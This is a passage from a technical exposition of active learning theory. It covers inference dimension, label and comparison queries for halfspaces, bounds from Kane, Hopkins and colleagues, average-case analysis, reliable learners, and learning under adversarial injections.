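| Intervals of any width | Labels | 2 | Infinite | 1/ε |
| Quadratics on a line | Labels | 3 | Infinite | 1/ε |
| Quadratics on a line | Labels and comparisons | 3 | At most 5 | log(1/ε) |
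| Half-planes | Labels | 3 | Infinite | 1/ε |
| Half-planes | Labels and comparisons | 3 | 5 | log(1/ε) |

For halfspaces in three or more dimensions, the inference dimension is infinite even with comparisons, unless the data or the rules satisfy further conditions.

The hard distribution can change with the target error ε. It can consist of 100 points for an error of 0.01 and 1,000 different points for an error of 0.001. An infinite inference dimension therefore doesn't show that any one distribution stays hard as ε shrinks. A finite dimension guarantees an advantage over passive learning only when ε is small enough. For example, with label queries alone and a dimension of a million, an active learner aiming for an error of 0.01 may do no better than a passive one.

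### What the theorem leaves open

The gap between the lower bound of k/2 and the upper bound of k log k log n is wide. For half-planes, this lower bound is two queries, while the upper bound for a million points is in the thousands. More careful proofs cannot close the gap completely, because classes with the same inference dimension can need very different numbers of queries. Thresholds have dimension 3 and need about log₂ n labels. By contrast, if at most one of 100 boxes holds a prize and any number of further boxes are known to be empty, the dimension with labels alone is 101, but 100 labels are enough for a pool of any size. The dimension reliably separates the finite case from the infinite one, but within the finite case it gives only a rough estimate of the number of queries needed.

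The upper bound is nearly tight in one well-studied case, where the examples are all 2^N combinations of N yes-or-no features and the rules are halfspaces. Kane and colleagues show that with comparisons the inference dimension is at most a constant multiple of N log N, so by the theorem, on the order of N² log² N queries are enough to label all 2^N points. There are 2^(N²) possible labellings, up to a constant in the exponent, so any method based on yes-or-no questions needs at least on the order of N² questions. The lower bound of k/2 is too weak to show this, because k is at most of order N log N.

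One of the two extra logarithms comes from sorting each sample as if any order were possible. But a linear score with r features can put m points in at most (2em²)^r different orders, where e is about 2.718. Fredman's 1976 sorting method uses this kind of restriction to sort with at most 2m + log₂(number of possible orders) comparisons. For 20 points in the plane, that is about 62 comparisons instead of 86. In general, it replaces k log k with k + r log k, which is smaller when k is much larger than r. In the k-SUM paper, Kane and colleagues use this to reach N² log N for the yes-or-no features and conjecture that the last logarithm can also be removed. They also remove the randomness. For halfspaces, every pool contains a fixed subset, of size on the order of k + r log k, whose answers settle at least an eighth of the pool whatever the true rule is.

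The lower bound is for the worst-case set of points and rule, which real data may not match. On the circle, a learner using labels alone needed only about log n of them when the labelling was drawn at random, even though the inference dimension there is infinite. Hopkins and colleagues address this with an average-case version of the dimension, which measures how likely a random sample is to contain no inferable point.

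The theorem counts questions but not computation. In each round the learner has to test every remaining point to see whether the answers determine its label. For halfspaces, this test is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. The learner first finds a rule that fits all the answers and notes how it labels the point. It then checks whether any other weights and offset fit the same answers but give the opposite label. If none do, the label is certain. In the plane, each program has three unknowns and 39 constraints, 20 from the labels and 19 from the order of the scores. Because the pool shrinks quickly, a million points require about 1.3 million programs in total, which an ordinary computer can easily solve.

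The algorithm takes too long to run when the pool is exponentially large. With N yes-or-no features, the learner needs only about N² log N answers but must test 2^N points, which for N = 50 means solving more than 10^15 linear programs. Kane and colleagues left open whether another method could find all the labels in time polynomial in N. The algorithm also keeps the whole pool in memory. Hopkins and colleagues, in their work on bounded memory, avoid storing the whole pool for classes with a stronger property called lossless compression.

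The linear programs also assume that every answer is correct. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues note in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) that the method is sensitive to errors in both labels and comparisons. A single wrong answer can exclude the true rule from the version space. The learner may then find that no rule fits, which reveals the mistake, or it may infer false labels and treat them as certain.

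## Halfspaces in three or more dimensions

With three features, comparisons no longer help in the worst case. Kane and colleagues prove that the inference dimension of halfspaces in three-dimensional space is infinite, even when the learner can compare any two points, so the worst-case number of queries grows like 1/ε. They also prove that comparisons again reduce the number of queries if the features have limited precision or the scores do not differ too much in size.

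### Points that comparisons cannot separate

The construction uses homogeneous halfspaces, whose score is ⟨w, x⟩ with no offset. Choose a number M greater than 7 and take the n points

x_j = M^j · (1, j, j²), for j = 1, …, n.

Under the weights (a, b, c), the score of x_j is M^j(a + bj + cj²). The available scores are therefore all the quadratics in j, multiplied by M^j. They include

g_i(j) = M^j (2(j − i)² − 1), for i = 0, 1, …, n,

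which has the weights (2i² − 1, −4i, 2). The bracket is −1 when j = i and at least 1 for every other whole number j. So g_0 makes all n points positive, and each of the other rules g_i makes x_i negative and the rest positive. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which swaps positive and negative throughout but does not affect the argument.)

These rules also agree about the order of the points. From one j to the next, the absolute value of the bracket can fall by a factor of at most 7, while M^j rises by a factor of more than 7. The absolute score therefore always rises with j. With n = 3 and M = 20, the scores are:

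| Rule | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 | Score of x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g_0 | 20 | 2,800 | 136,000 |
| g_1 | −20 | 400 | 56,000 |
| g_2 | 20 | −400 | 8,000 |
| g_3 | 140 | 400 | −8,000 |

Suppose g_0 is the true rule and we query only x_1 and x_3. Both g_0 and g_2 make these two points positive and rank x_3 higher, but they label x_2 differently, so the answers do not determine the label of x_2. The same holds for x_1 with g_1 and for x_3 with g_3. The construction works for every n, so no set size guarantees a point whose label can be inferred from the others.

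The general lower bound gives n/2 queries for such a set, because a comparison involves two points. Here the learner needs n, as many as it would take to request every label. If a is less than b, comparing x_a with x_b gives the same answer under g_0 as under every rival except g_b. Each query, of either kind, therefore rules out at most one of the n rivals.

### The effect of rescaling

Multiplying a point by a positive number multiplies its score under a homogeneous halfspace by the same number. The label stays the same, but the point's rank can change. If two points score 3 and 5, multiplying the first by 10 raises its score to 30, which ranks it above the second.

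An adversary can use this to fix the order of the absolute scores in advance. Given any finite set of points and any finite list of homogeneous halfspaces, with no point on a boundary, the adversary multiplies the second point by a number large enough that its absolute score exceeds the first point's under every halfspace on the list. It then scales the third point relative to the second in the same way, and so on. The later of any two points then scores higher if it is positive and lower if it is negative. Comparing them reveals only the later point's label, so every comparison is equivalent to a label query. Any lower bound for label queries that uses finitely many homogeneous halfspaces therefore holds for comparisons too.

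*Generalized comparison trees for point-location problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2018) also traces the lower bound to these differences in scale, and removes it by letting the learner reweight the two scores before comparing them. Hopkins and colleagues show that the hard sets are rare in random data from many common distributions.

Rescaling matters for real annotators as well. Suppose a learner describes each film review by its word counts, and a weighted sum of the counts determines whether the review is favourable. Repeating the full text of a review doubles the sum, but a person asked which of two reviews is more favourable probably judges the average tone and ignores the length. The person's labels then fit a homogeneous halfspace in the word counts, but the comparisons do not, so the learner may infer false labels. Dividing each count by the length of the review solves the problem,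 because the average tone is linear in the resulting frequencies. The learner could not have discovered from labels alone that it had chosen the wrong features.

### Why half-planes escape

This result is consistent with the inference dimension of 5 for half-planes. The learner can treat an affine half-plane as a homogeneous halfspace in three dimensions by writing the point (p, q) as (1, p, q) and using the offset as the weight of the first coordinate. All such points lie on the plane where the first coordinate is 1. Comparisons work well on the points (1, j, j²), which lie on that plane, but multiplying them by M^j moves them off it.

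An adversary confined to the plane cannot freely rescale points, because multiplying (p, q) by 10 leaves the offset unchanged and so can change the label. For example, under the score p + q − 3, the point (1, 1) is negative and (10, 10) is positive.

The proof for half-planes also requires the directions between points to lie in one plane, as they do on the sheet. The rescaled points differ in all three coordinates, so three directions between them can be linearly independent.

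The lower bound also applies to affine halfspaces in three dimensions, since these include the homogeneous halfspaces. It extends to higher dimensions because the extra coordinates can be set to zero. Homogeneous halfspaces in two dimensions are also affine half-planes, so their inference dimension is at most 5. The worst case therefore changes at three dimensions for both kinds of halfspace.

Halfspaces can be learned quickly if the learner may ask for the label of any point it constructs. *Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) proves that about d log n such queries are enough to label any n points with d features.

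### Features with limited precision

The hard example requires enormous numbers. Even with M = 8, one coordinate of the thousandth point has 910 digits. Kane and colleagues show that sets like this always need such numbers. If each of the d features is a whole number from 0 to N, the inference dimension with comparisons is at most

16d log₂(4Nd).

The proof looks for a coincidence among the differences between points:

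1. Take any k points, with k even, and any true halfspace. At least m = k/2 of the points share a label. Suppose it is positive, and number these points x_1, …, x_m in order of rising score.
2. Call the differences Δ_i = x_{i+1} − x_i "steps". The score does not fall along any step. Choose some of the m − 1 steps and add them up. There are 2^(m−1) possible choices, and each total is a list of d whole numbers between −mN and mN. At most (2mN + 1)^d such lists exist.
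3. If there are more choices than lists, two different choices have the same total. Subtracting one from the other gives α_1Δ_1 + … + α_{m−1}Δ_{m−1} = 0, where each α_i is −1, 0 or 1 and not all are 0.
4. Let Δ_p be the last step whose coefficient is not 0. Reverse all the signs if necessary, so that α_p = −1. Then add x_{p+1} − x_1 = Δ_1 + … + Δ_p to both sides. The step Δ_p cancels on the side with the coefficients, which leaves

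x_{p+1} − x_1 = (α_1 + 1)Δ_1 + … + (α_{p−1} + 1)Δ_{p−1}.

Every coefficient on the right is 0, 1 or 2, and the steps there involve only x_1 to x_p. The answers about those points show that the score does not fall along any of these steps. So f(x_{p+1}) ≥ f(x_1) ≥ 0, and the learner can infer that x_{p+1} is positive. The same argument applies to negative points, starting from the highest score and working down.

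The simplest coincidence is a step that repeats an earlier one. Suppose a doctor says that patient 2 is at least as sick as patient 1, and that patient 3 needs treatment. If patient 4's measurements differ from patient 3's exactly as patient 2's differ from patient 1's, then patient 4 is at least as sick as patient 3 and also needs treatment. The general proof allows coincidences between sums of several steps, and with enough points some of these sums must coincide. The proof uses only differences, in which the offset cancels, so the bound also holds for affine halfspaces.

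In terms of k, the condition for a coincidence is

2^(k/2) > 2(kN + 1)^d.

This gives much smaller values than the rounded formula. With three features recorded as whole numbers up to 1,000, the smallest even k is 102, whereas the formula gives about 650. Recording the features a thousand times more finely, up to a million, raises k to only 166.

For three features, the inference dimension can grow in proportion to the number of bits per coordinate, as in the upper bound. With M = 8, n rescaled points need about 3n + 2 log₂ n bits per coordinate, and the inference dimension is greater than n.

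The condition limits the range of the numbers as well as their digits. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers range from about 10^−308 to 10^308, so they can store more than 600 of the rescaled points exactly if all the points are first multiplied by the same small constant. Storing data on a computer therefore doesn't guarantee a small inference dimension, but measurements such as age or blood pressure easily meet the condition.

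The bound is better for sparse data. In the k-SUM paper, Kane and colleagues show that the inference dimension is of order d log w when each point has whole-number features whose absolute values add up to at most w. For word counts, w is the length of the longest document, which may be far smaller than the vocabulary.

### Scores of comparable size

The second condition allows features with unlimited precision but restricts the scores. The minimal ratio η is the smallest absolute score in the pool divided by the largest. For the three points in the table it is 20/136,000 under g_0, or about 0.00015, and each further point reduces it by a factor of more than M. Kane and colleagues prove that if every rule in the class has a minimal ratio of at least η on the pool, the inference dimension is at most

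10d log₂(d + 1) log₂(2/η).

With unlimited precision, the totals may all be different, so the proof uses two that are nearly equal. The smallest allowed score is far enough from zero to make up for the difference. The simplified version here measures volumes using the steps between successive points, as Kane and colleagues do in their work on generalized comparisons.

Let C be the smallest convex set that contains the origin and all the steps Δ_1, …, Δ_{m−1}. Around each of the 2^(m−1) totals, place a copy of C shrunk by the factor η/4. Each copy has (η/4)^d times the volume of C. All of them fit inside a copy of C enlarged m times, which has m^d times its volume. (If the steps span fewer than d dimensions, the same argument works with the smaller number.) The small copies must therefore overlap somewhere if

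2^(m−1) > (4m/η)^d.

Where two copies overlap, their totals differ by η/4 times the difference between two points u and v of C. The algebra from the grid proof now gives

x_{p+1} − x_1 = (α_1 + 1)Δ_1 + … + (α_{p−1} + 1)Δ_{p−1} + (η/4)(u − v).

Suppose a rule in the class fits the answers about the points other than x_{p+1}, and let F be its largest absolute score in the pool. Its score does not fall along the first p − 1 steps. No step changes the score by more than 2F, so the scores of u and v differ by at most 4F. So the last term can lower the score of x_{p+1} by at most ηF. Since x_1 is positive and no absolute score is below ηF, x_1 scores at least ηF. The score of x_{p+1} is therefore at least ηF − ηF = 0, and the point is positive.

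The two conditions have nearly the same form, with 4/η here in place of 2N, so a minimal ratio of η has about the same effect as a grid with N = 2/η. For three features, the volume condition gives k = 88 when η is 0.01 and k = 174 when η is one in a million.

A learner can check the range and precision of its features before making any queries, but the minimal ratio depends on the unknown rule. The learner has to assume a value η for this ratio and use it to decide which labels the answers determine. If the true ratio is smaller than η, some inferred labels may be wrong. On a grid, the inferences are valid for any halfspace, and N affects only the number of queries.

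A more familiar measure of how clearly a boundary separates the data is the margin γ, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. Dividing it by ρ, the length of the longest data vector, makes it independent of the overall scale. For a homogeneous halfspace, no point is farther than ρ from the boundary, so

γ/ρ ≤ η.

A large normalised margin therefore guarantees a large minimal ratio, but the minimal ratio can be large even when the margin is small. If the data are the d unit vectors along the axes and every weight is 1 or −1, all absolute scores are equal, so the minimal ratio η is 1, while the normalised margin is 1/√d. Changing the unit of one feature, say from kilograms to grams, can change the normalised margin but not the minimal ratio, because the feature's weight changes to compensate.

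### A large margin with many features

The bound for the minimal ratio also grows with the number of features d. Kane and colleagues showed that it cannot depend on the margin alone, as some guarantees in learning theory do. They found a set of n unit vectors in n + 1 dimensions, with a margin of at least 1/8, on which a learner needs on the order of n queries.

Each point has a feature of its own, and all n points share one more. The point x_j has the value 1/√2 for feature j and for the shared feature, and 0 elsewhere. The true rule gives the shared feature a weight of −1/2 and every other feature a weight of 0, so each point scores about −0.35. The rival for x_i adds a weight of 1 on feature i, which raises the score of x_i to about 0.35 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The margin is about 0.32 under each rival and larger under the true rule, and the minimal ratio is 1. This description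 is slightly simplified, because the published version adds tiny weights to avoid ties.

No question about the other points can distinguish the two rules, because even the exact scores of those points are the same under both. The margin stays large because the shared feature makes all n points negative with a single weight. Without that feature, a rule would need a separate weight for each point, and the margin would shrink like 1/√n.

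Multiplying these points by √2 makes every coordinate zero or one, so limiting precision doesn't remove the dependence on d either. With d yes-or-no features, the inference dimension is at least d and at most 16d log₂(4d).

### The corners of a cube

As a numerical example of the bounds, suppose each example is described by d yes-or-no features. The pool contains all 2^d possible examples, one for each corner of a d-dimensional cube, and the rule can be any affine halfspace.

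With labels alone, a learner may need all 2^d queries, because for every corner some halfspace makes that corner positive and all others negative. This halfspace gives weight 1 to each feature that the corner has and −1 to each feature that it lacks, so restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1 makes little difference. *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (2014) gives a lower bound of 2^(d−o(d)) label queries for this case, where o(d) is a term that grows more slowly than d. The bound depends on negative weights, because known methods need only polynomially many labels in d when the weights are whole numbers from 0 to a fixed t.

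When all the corners are negative, comparisons reduce the number of queries needed to d + 1. The learner compares the corner with no features to each of the d corners with exactly one, and each answer gives the sign of one weight. The corner that has exactly the features with non-negative weights scores highest, so the learner queries its label last. If that label is negative, so is every other label. For d = 20, this takes 21 queries instead of 1,048,576.

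For an arbitrary halfspace, setting N = 1 in the grid condition gives

2^(k/2) > 2(k + 1)^d.

The smallest even k is 340 for 20 features and 550 for 30. With 20 features, a sample of 4k points has 1,360 points, and labelling and sorting them takes about 15,500 queries. The general bound, 2q(4k) log₂ n, is 40 times that when n is about a million.

| Features | Corners | k | General bound | Bound with better sorting and counting |
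|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 340 | 0.62 million | 22,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 550 | 1.60 million | 70,000 |

The general bound saves less than half of the labels for 20 features, and for 19 or fewer it exceeds the number of corners. Much of the bound's size comes from loose estimates in the proof. Fredman's method sorts the 1,360 points with about 3,200 comparisons instead of 14,200. On average, at most a quarter of the corners survive each round, so at most 4,096 are left on average after four rounds, and the learner can request their labels. The total is about 22,000 queries, or 2 per cent of the corners.

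With 1,000 yes-or-no features, k is about 30,000, and the general bound is smaller than the pool only if the pool has more than about 110 million points. The better sorting and counting lower that figure to about half a million. For data with many features and a modest pool, these results therefore don't guarantee fewer queries than labeling every point.

### Finding the labels quickly

These figures count only queries, and the algorithm's running time is still exponential in d. Kane and colleagues left open whether a learner could find all the labels in time polynomial in d. Such a learner would not have time to write out 2^d labels, so it would have to return a compact description of them, such as a set of weights.

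The problem is closely related to SUBSET-SUM, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly zero. If the numbers are the weights, each corner of the cube selects a subset, and the corner's score is the sum of that subset. SUBSET-SUM is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Yet Kane and colleagues solve it with on the order of d² log d label and comparison queries, not counting any other computation. The hardness of SUBSET-SUM does not settle the open question, because a set of weights describes every label even when it is hard to tell from the weights whether any corner scores exactly zero.

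*Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) makes progress on the case where the corners have exactly r ones, which corresponds to the k-SUM problem with k = r, and the weights are whole numbers of size at most B. Its method uses on the order of (d + rB) log(rB) queries and runs in time polynomial in d and B. It first sorts all the permitted subsets by comparisons and then finds zero by binary search. The same plan took 20 million comparisons for a million arbitrary points. Sorting takes fewer comparisons here than for arbitrary points because the sums can take only 2rB + 1 different values, however many subsets there are. The paper treats SUBSET-SUM in the same way.

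This does not give a polynomial-time method for all halfspaces on the cube, because most of them need very large weights. Integer weights of size at most B allow only (2B + 1)^d combinations, each with at most about 2dB useful offsets, but halfspaces can produce 2 to a power proportional to d² labellings. To cover them all, B must grow exponentially with d, so a running time polynomial in B is exponential in d.

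## Typical data and learners that never err

In three dimensions, comparisons fail on point sets in which each point is several times larger than the one before, but random draws from common distributions almost never look like that. Hopkins and colleagues, in their paper on linear classifiers, therefore studied how often a random set of k points contains no inferable point, instead of requiring every set to contain one. For many distributions this is so rare that comparisons again reduce the number of queries to a power of log(1/ε), in any number of dimensions.

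### Average inference dimension

Fix a distribution of examples, a class of rules and the permitted questions. The average inference dimension is a function g such that, for every rule in the class,

Pr[n random points contain no inferable point] ≤ g(n).

The name is slightly misleading because a dimension is usually a whole number. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hopkins and colleagues suggested "inference dimension tail bound" instead.

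A small g(n) is not enough by itself, because the points left undecided after the first round of boosting are no longer typical of the distribution. The learner therefore needs every set of k points in its pool to contain an inferable one. Suppose the pool consists of n random points. Any particular k of them are a random sample of size k, so they contain no inferable point with probability at most g(k). There are C(n, k) ways to choose k points from n, and the chance that at least one choice fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Hence

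Pr[the pool has inference dimension at most k] ≥ 1 − C(n, k) g(k).

(Strictly, the definition of g considers one rule at a time, so this bound covers the true rule and not all rules together. The learner needs no more, because all its answers come from the true rule.)

When the pool has inference dimension at most k, the learner needs at most 2q(4k) log₂ n queries on average, by the theorem of Kane and colleagues. When the dimension is larger, the learner still makes no mistakes, because it infers only what the answers determine. At worst it requests all n labels, so this case adds at most n · C(n, k) g(k) to the average.

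For this to be useful, g has to fall faster than C(n, k) grows. Since C(n, k) is at most n^k, a function of the form g(k) = 2^(−ck²) gives a failure probability of at most

2^(−k(ck − log₂ n)),

which is tiny once k is slightly larger than (log₂ n)/c. With c = 1 and a pool of a million points, k = 22 fails with probability below 2^(−45). Squaring the size of the pool only doubles the k that the learner needs.

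Labels alone don't achieve this. With only labels, g(k) is about k^(−ck) for some constant c when the points are spread evenly over a convex region. Since C(n, k) is at least (n/k)^k, the bound is useful only if k exceeds n^(1/(1+c)), which is a power of n rather than a logarithm.

### What the data must satisfy

For halfspaces with comparisons, Hopkins and colleagues require the distribution to have two properties, possibly after an invertible affine change of coordinates, such as a shift or a change of units. This change is allowed because it does not affect what the answers determine.

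- Concentration: few points lie very far out. For every α > 0, Pr[‖x‖ > dα] ≤ c₁/α.
- Anti-concentration: few points lie close to any one hyperplane. For every α > 0, every unit vector v and every offset b, Pr[|⟨v, x⟩ + b| ≤ α] ≤ c₂α.

The constants c₁ and c₂ affect the final bounds only through their logarithms. Concentration is a weak requirement, and any distribution whose points have a finite average length satisfies it. Both properties hold for log-concave distributions, whose density is e raised to a concave function. These include Gaussians and the uniform distribution on any convex region. Some distributions with heavier tails also have both properties.

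Anti-concentration fails whenever a single hyperplane contains a fixed share of the data. A yes-or-no feature can cause this, because all the examples with the value 0 lie on one hyperplane. Word counts have the same problem, since most of them are zero. The theorem therefore excludes many ordinary data sets. However, these features usually take small whole-number values, which the grid bound of Kane and colleagues covers. If a table also contains continuous measurements, the bound applies to the whole table once those measurements are recorded to a fixed number of digits.

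### Why random samples almost never fail

Under the two conditions, and for n at least of order d log² d, the average inference dimension satisfies

g(n) ≤ 2^(−Ω(n²/(d log d))).

The symbol Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". For a fixed number of features this is 2^(−Ω_d(n²)), where the subscript shows that the constant may depend on d. The proof reduces the question to the minimal ratio, the smallest absolute score divided by the largest:

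1. Take n random points and any halfspace. Set aside the n/3 points nearest the boundary and the n/3 farthest from it.
2. The n/3 points in between include an inferable one if their minimal ratio is at least some η. By the bound of Kane and colleagues, η can be as small as 2 to the power −an/(d log d), where a is a constant. The requirement becomes exponentially easier to meet as n grows.
3. The largest remaining score can be too large only if at least n/3 points lie outside a ball of radius r, where r is about η^(−1/3). By concentration, each point does so with probability at most c₁d/r.
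4. The smallest remaining score can be too small only if at least n/3 points lie within about 1/r² of the boundary. Anti-concentration makes this similarly unlikely for each point.

A failure thus requires n/3 independent points to each satisfy a condition whose probability is exponentially small in n. The product of these probabilities is exponentially small in n².

The proof must also allow for every choice of n/3 points and for infinitely many halfspaces. There are at most 2^n choices of points, and a finite list of representative strips covers all the halfspaces that pass near the ball. Together these multiply the failure probability by 2 to a power proportional to n, and that exponent is negligible beside n². If a halfspace's boundary is far from the ball, the remaining scores differ by at most a factor of three.

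Typical samples pass this test easily. With ten features and 1,200 points, the middle third contains 400 points. For m = 200 and d = 10, the volume condition 2^(m−1) > (4m/η)^d holds when the minimal ratio η is above about 0.0008. If the data are Gaussian and the boundary passes through the centre, the absolute scores in the middle third usually run from about 0.43 to 0.97 standard deviations. The ratio of the smallest to the largest is then about 0.44, more than 500 times what the condition requires.

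### The bounds for each kind of learner

Hopkins and colleagues worked out how many examples or queries different learners need when the examples are spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball and the rule is an affine halfspace. An ordinary learner (PAC, or "probably approximately correct") must have error at most ε, and a reliable learner must have coverage of at least 1−ε. The passive rows count randomly drawn examples, for which the learner receives every permitted answer, and the active rows count queries. The last column evaluates the formulas at d = 10 and ε = 0.01, with logarithms to base 2.

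| Learner | Questions | Mode | Number needed | d = 10, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Labels | Passive | About d/ε | 1,000 |
| Ordinary | Labels | Active | At least (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) | 43 |
| Ordinary | Labels and comparisons | Passive | At least 1/ε | 100 |
| Ordinary | Labels and comparisons | Active | About d log(1/ε) | 66 |
| Reliable | Labels | Passive | About (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) | 100 billion |
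| Reliable | Labels | Active | At least (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) | 1 billion |
| Reliable | Labels and comparisons | Passive | About d/ε | 1,000 |
| Reliable | Labels and comparisons | Active | About d log²(1/ε) | 440 |

The figure of about d log(1/ε) applies to every log-concave distribution. The upper bounds for reliable learners with comparisons apply to every distribution that meets the two conditions above.

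The last column shows how the formulas behave and does not predict how many queries a learner would actually need, because every formula omits constant factors and some also omit logarithms. For ordinary active learners, it gives 43 for labels alone and 66 with comparisons, but this does not show that labels alone are better, because the 43 comes from a lower bound with an unknown constant. The two formulas cross at an error of about 0.005, and at an error of one in a million they give about 81,000 for labels alone and 200 with comparisons.

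For reliable learners with comparisons, restoring the omitted logarithms, but not the constants, raises the bounds at ε = 0.01 from 1,000 to about 33,000 for the passive learner and from 440 to about 16,000 for the active one. The active learner therefore has little advantage under these bounds at that error rate. At ε = 0.000001, the bounds are about 770 million for the passive learner and 98,000 for the active one.

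The omitted constants can also make the number of labels needed look too small. When all the sampled points are positive, a reliable learner that uses only labels can label only the points inside their convex hull. A point near the surface of the ball lies outside the hull whenever the thin cap beyond it contains no sampled point. In ten dimensions, a cap one thousandth of the radius deep holds less than 2 × 10^(−16) of the ball. Adding up the chances of empty caps shows that even 10^15 random examples leave more than 1 per cent of the ball uncovered on average. The number of labels needed is therefore at least 10,000 times the 100 billion in the table.

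### Why a learner needs both

The central finding is that a learner needs only about d log(1/ε) answers if it both chooses its examples and asks for comparisons. If it does only one of these, the number of answers it needs grows like a power of 1/ε.

Active learning with labels fails because one class may lie entirely within a small cap of the ball. A cap of depth h has a base of radius about √h, so its volume is proportional to h^((d+1)/2) and it covers a surface area proportional to h^((d−1)/2). If each cap holds a fraction 2ε of the examples, about (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) caps fit without overlapping. An adversary makes one cap negative and everything else positive. The learner can test at most one cap with each label query, so it has to search a constant fraction of the caps. The exponent (d−1)/(d+1) is 1/3 for a disc, 9/11 in ten dimensions and close to 1 in high dimensions, where choosing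 which examples to label hardly reduces the dependence on ε.

The bound holds even if the learner constructs its own points, as long as they lie inside the ball. Points outside the ball would help the learner, because the label of a very distant point reveals which way the boundary faces.

All these hard rules have one very rare class. If the boundary passes through the centre, both classes are equally common, and Balcan and Long's 2013 algorithm needs only about d log(1/ε) labels and no comparisons. On data like these, comparisons are necessary only because the offset is unknown.

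A passive learner with comparisons fails on the two parallel boundaries described earlier because it cannot tell them apart until its sample contains a point in the cap.

The learner that does both begins by treating each comparison of x and y as a label query about x − y, for a halfspace with the same weights and no offset. Differences between log-concave examples are also log-concave, so the learner can run Balcan and Long's algorithm on them to find the direction of the weights to within an angle of order ε/log(1/ε). It then projects about 1/ε fresh examples onto that direction and finds where the sign changes by binary search. It repeats the projection and search about log(1/δ) times and takes the median. Comparisons show the direction in which the rare class must lie, and choosing which examples to label lets the learner search along that direction instead of waiting for a random example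 from that class.

No method based on yes-or-no questions can do much better, because locating a halfspace this precisely takes on the order of d log(1/ε) bits. Unlike the reliable learner, the algorithm needs to know the distribution of the examples, unless they already have mean zero and the same variance in every direction.

### Why reliability is expensive with labels

Classifying the points of a disc shows why never being wrong is harder than being nearly right. Suppose a learner requests labels at the nine corners of a regular polygon inscribed in the disc, and all nine are positive. The polygon leaves nine caps uncovered, each with about 0.9 per cent of the disc's area. A straight boundary that fits the labels can cut into only one cap, so an ordinary learner can label the whole disc positive and be wrong on less than 1 per cent of it. The labels don't determine which cap, if any,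 the boundary cuts, so a reliable learner must abstain on all nine, or 7.9 per cent of the disc. It needs a polygon with 26 corners to bring its abstentions below 1 per cent.

An ordinary learner's error is thus limited by the largest single cap, while a reliable learner abstains on all the caps combined. This gap grows quickly with the dimension d, because more of the ball's volume lies near its surface. If n points are placed perfectly, the fraction of the ball outside their hull is of order n^(−2/(d−1)). For random points, it is of order n^(−2/(d+1)). Setting these fractions equal to ε gives the exponents in the table.

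Comparisons rule out most of the caps. A rival rule that labels a point y negative must have its lowest scores near y, and the order of the sampled points shows roughly where the lowest scores are. The learner can therefore rule out a negative cap on the far side of the ball without any labels there. The remaining uncertainty lies mostly in one direction, so a reliable learner abstains on little more than an ordinary learner might get wrong. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, with comparisons, requiring reliability adds only logarithmic factors.

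The active reliable learner runs the boosting algorithm on a random pool, with samples of order d log d log n. It must also be able to label examples outside the pool, and symmetry guarantees this. If the learner queries at most a fraction ε of a random pool and infers the rest of the labels, it can infer the label of a fresh example with probability at least 1−ε, because that example could equally well have been any member of the pool.

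Hopkins and colleagues also ran simulations on up to 1,024 points in a three-dimensional ball, averaging 500 trials per setting. Their program starts with a sample of d + 1 points and doubles the sample size whenever a round determines the labels of fewer than half the remaining points, so it needs no estimate of the inference dimension. With comparisons, the number of queries grew exponentially more slowly than with labels alone, and roughly in proportion to d. But every boundary in these trials only touched the ball, so all the labels agreed. This is the hardest case for learning from labels alone, and the simulations don't show how much comparisons help when the boundary passes through the data.

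### What the reviewers questioned

According to the meta-review of Hopkins and colleagues' paper, all the reviewers supported publication. One wrote that many of the lower bounds apply known results in geometry directly. This is true of the packing of caps and the volumes of convex hulls, but it affects the bounds' originality, not their correctness. Another reviewer objected that the paper ignores noise and computing time. The objection about noise is justified. The one about computing time applies to the ordinary active learner, because Balcan and Long's algorithm is slow and its faster successor needs more queries. It doesn't apply to the reliable learner, which only solves linear programs and runs in polynomial time.

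The reviewer raised a more serious question about the last step of the main proof. The minimal-ratio bound of Kane and colleagues guarantees an inferable point only if every rule under consideration has a minimal ratio of at least η. The published proof does not rule out that a rule with a much smaller ratio could fit all the answers and still give the point x the opposite label. In that case, a learner that assumed a value for η could infer false labels, and one that considered all halfspaces might have less coverage than the theorem states.

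A short addition closes this gap. Take the more common class in the sample, say the positives, and set aside its lowest and highest scorers, an eighth of the sample at each end. Suppose a rival halfspace fits every answer that does not involve x, where x is the inferable point among those in between. The rival then ranks the other positives in the same order as the true rule does. The probability bounds hold for all halfspaces at once, so the rival also has few points near its boundary and few far away. Its scores for the other middle points therefore lie between ηF and F, for some F. If it gave x a negative score −t, the volume argument would imply

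−t ≥ ηF − (η/2)(F + t), or −t(1 − η/2) ≥ ηF/2.

This is impossible because the left side is negative and the right side is positive, so every halfspace that fits the answers makes x positive. The theorem holds with different constants, and the learner does not need to know the minimal ratio.

### Abstaining when an adversary adds examples

Inference dimension has since been used in a setting where the learner makes no queries. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, study a learner that receives T examples one at a time. Some are random draws from an unknown distribution, and an adversary inserts the others. For each example the learner either predicts the label or abstains, and then sees the true label. A wrong prediction always counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the example was a random draw. The learner never finds out which examples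 the adversary inserted.

Some errors are unavoidable here. Suppose the stream has a million examples in 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws on its own set of 1,000 points, exactly one of which is positive, and only one block, chosen in secret, is genuine. Until the learner has seen the positive point, predicting the label of a new point has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Abstaining is an error if the block is genuine, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Whatever the learner does, its expected number of errors is on the order of 1,000, or √T, where T is the number of examples. Edelman and Goel prove this lower bound for a class with a VC dimension of only 1.

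For classes with finite inference dimension k, they also give a learner that uses comparisons without asking for any:

1. For every set of k − 1 past examples, count how many different sets of answers to labels and comparisons are still possible, given the labels of all the other examples. Add up these counts.
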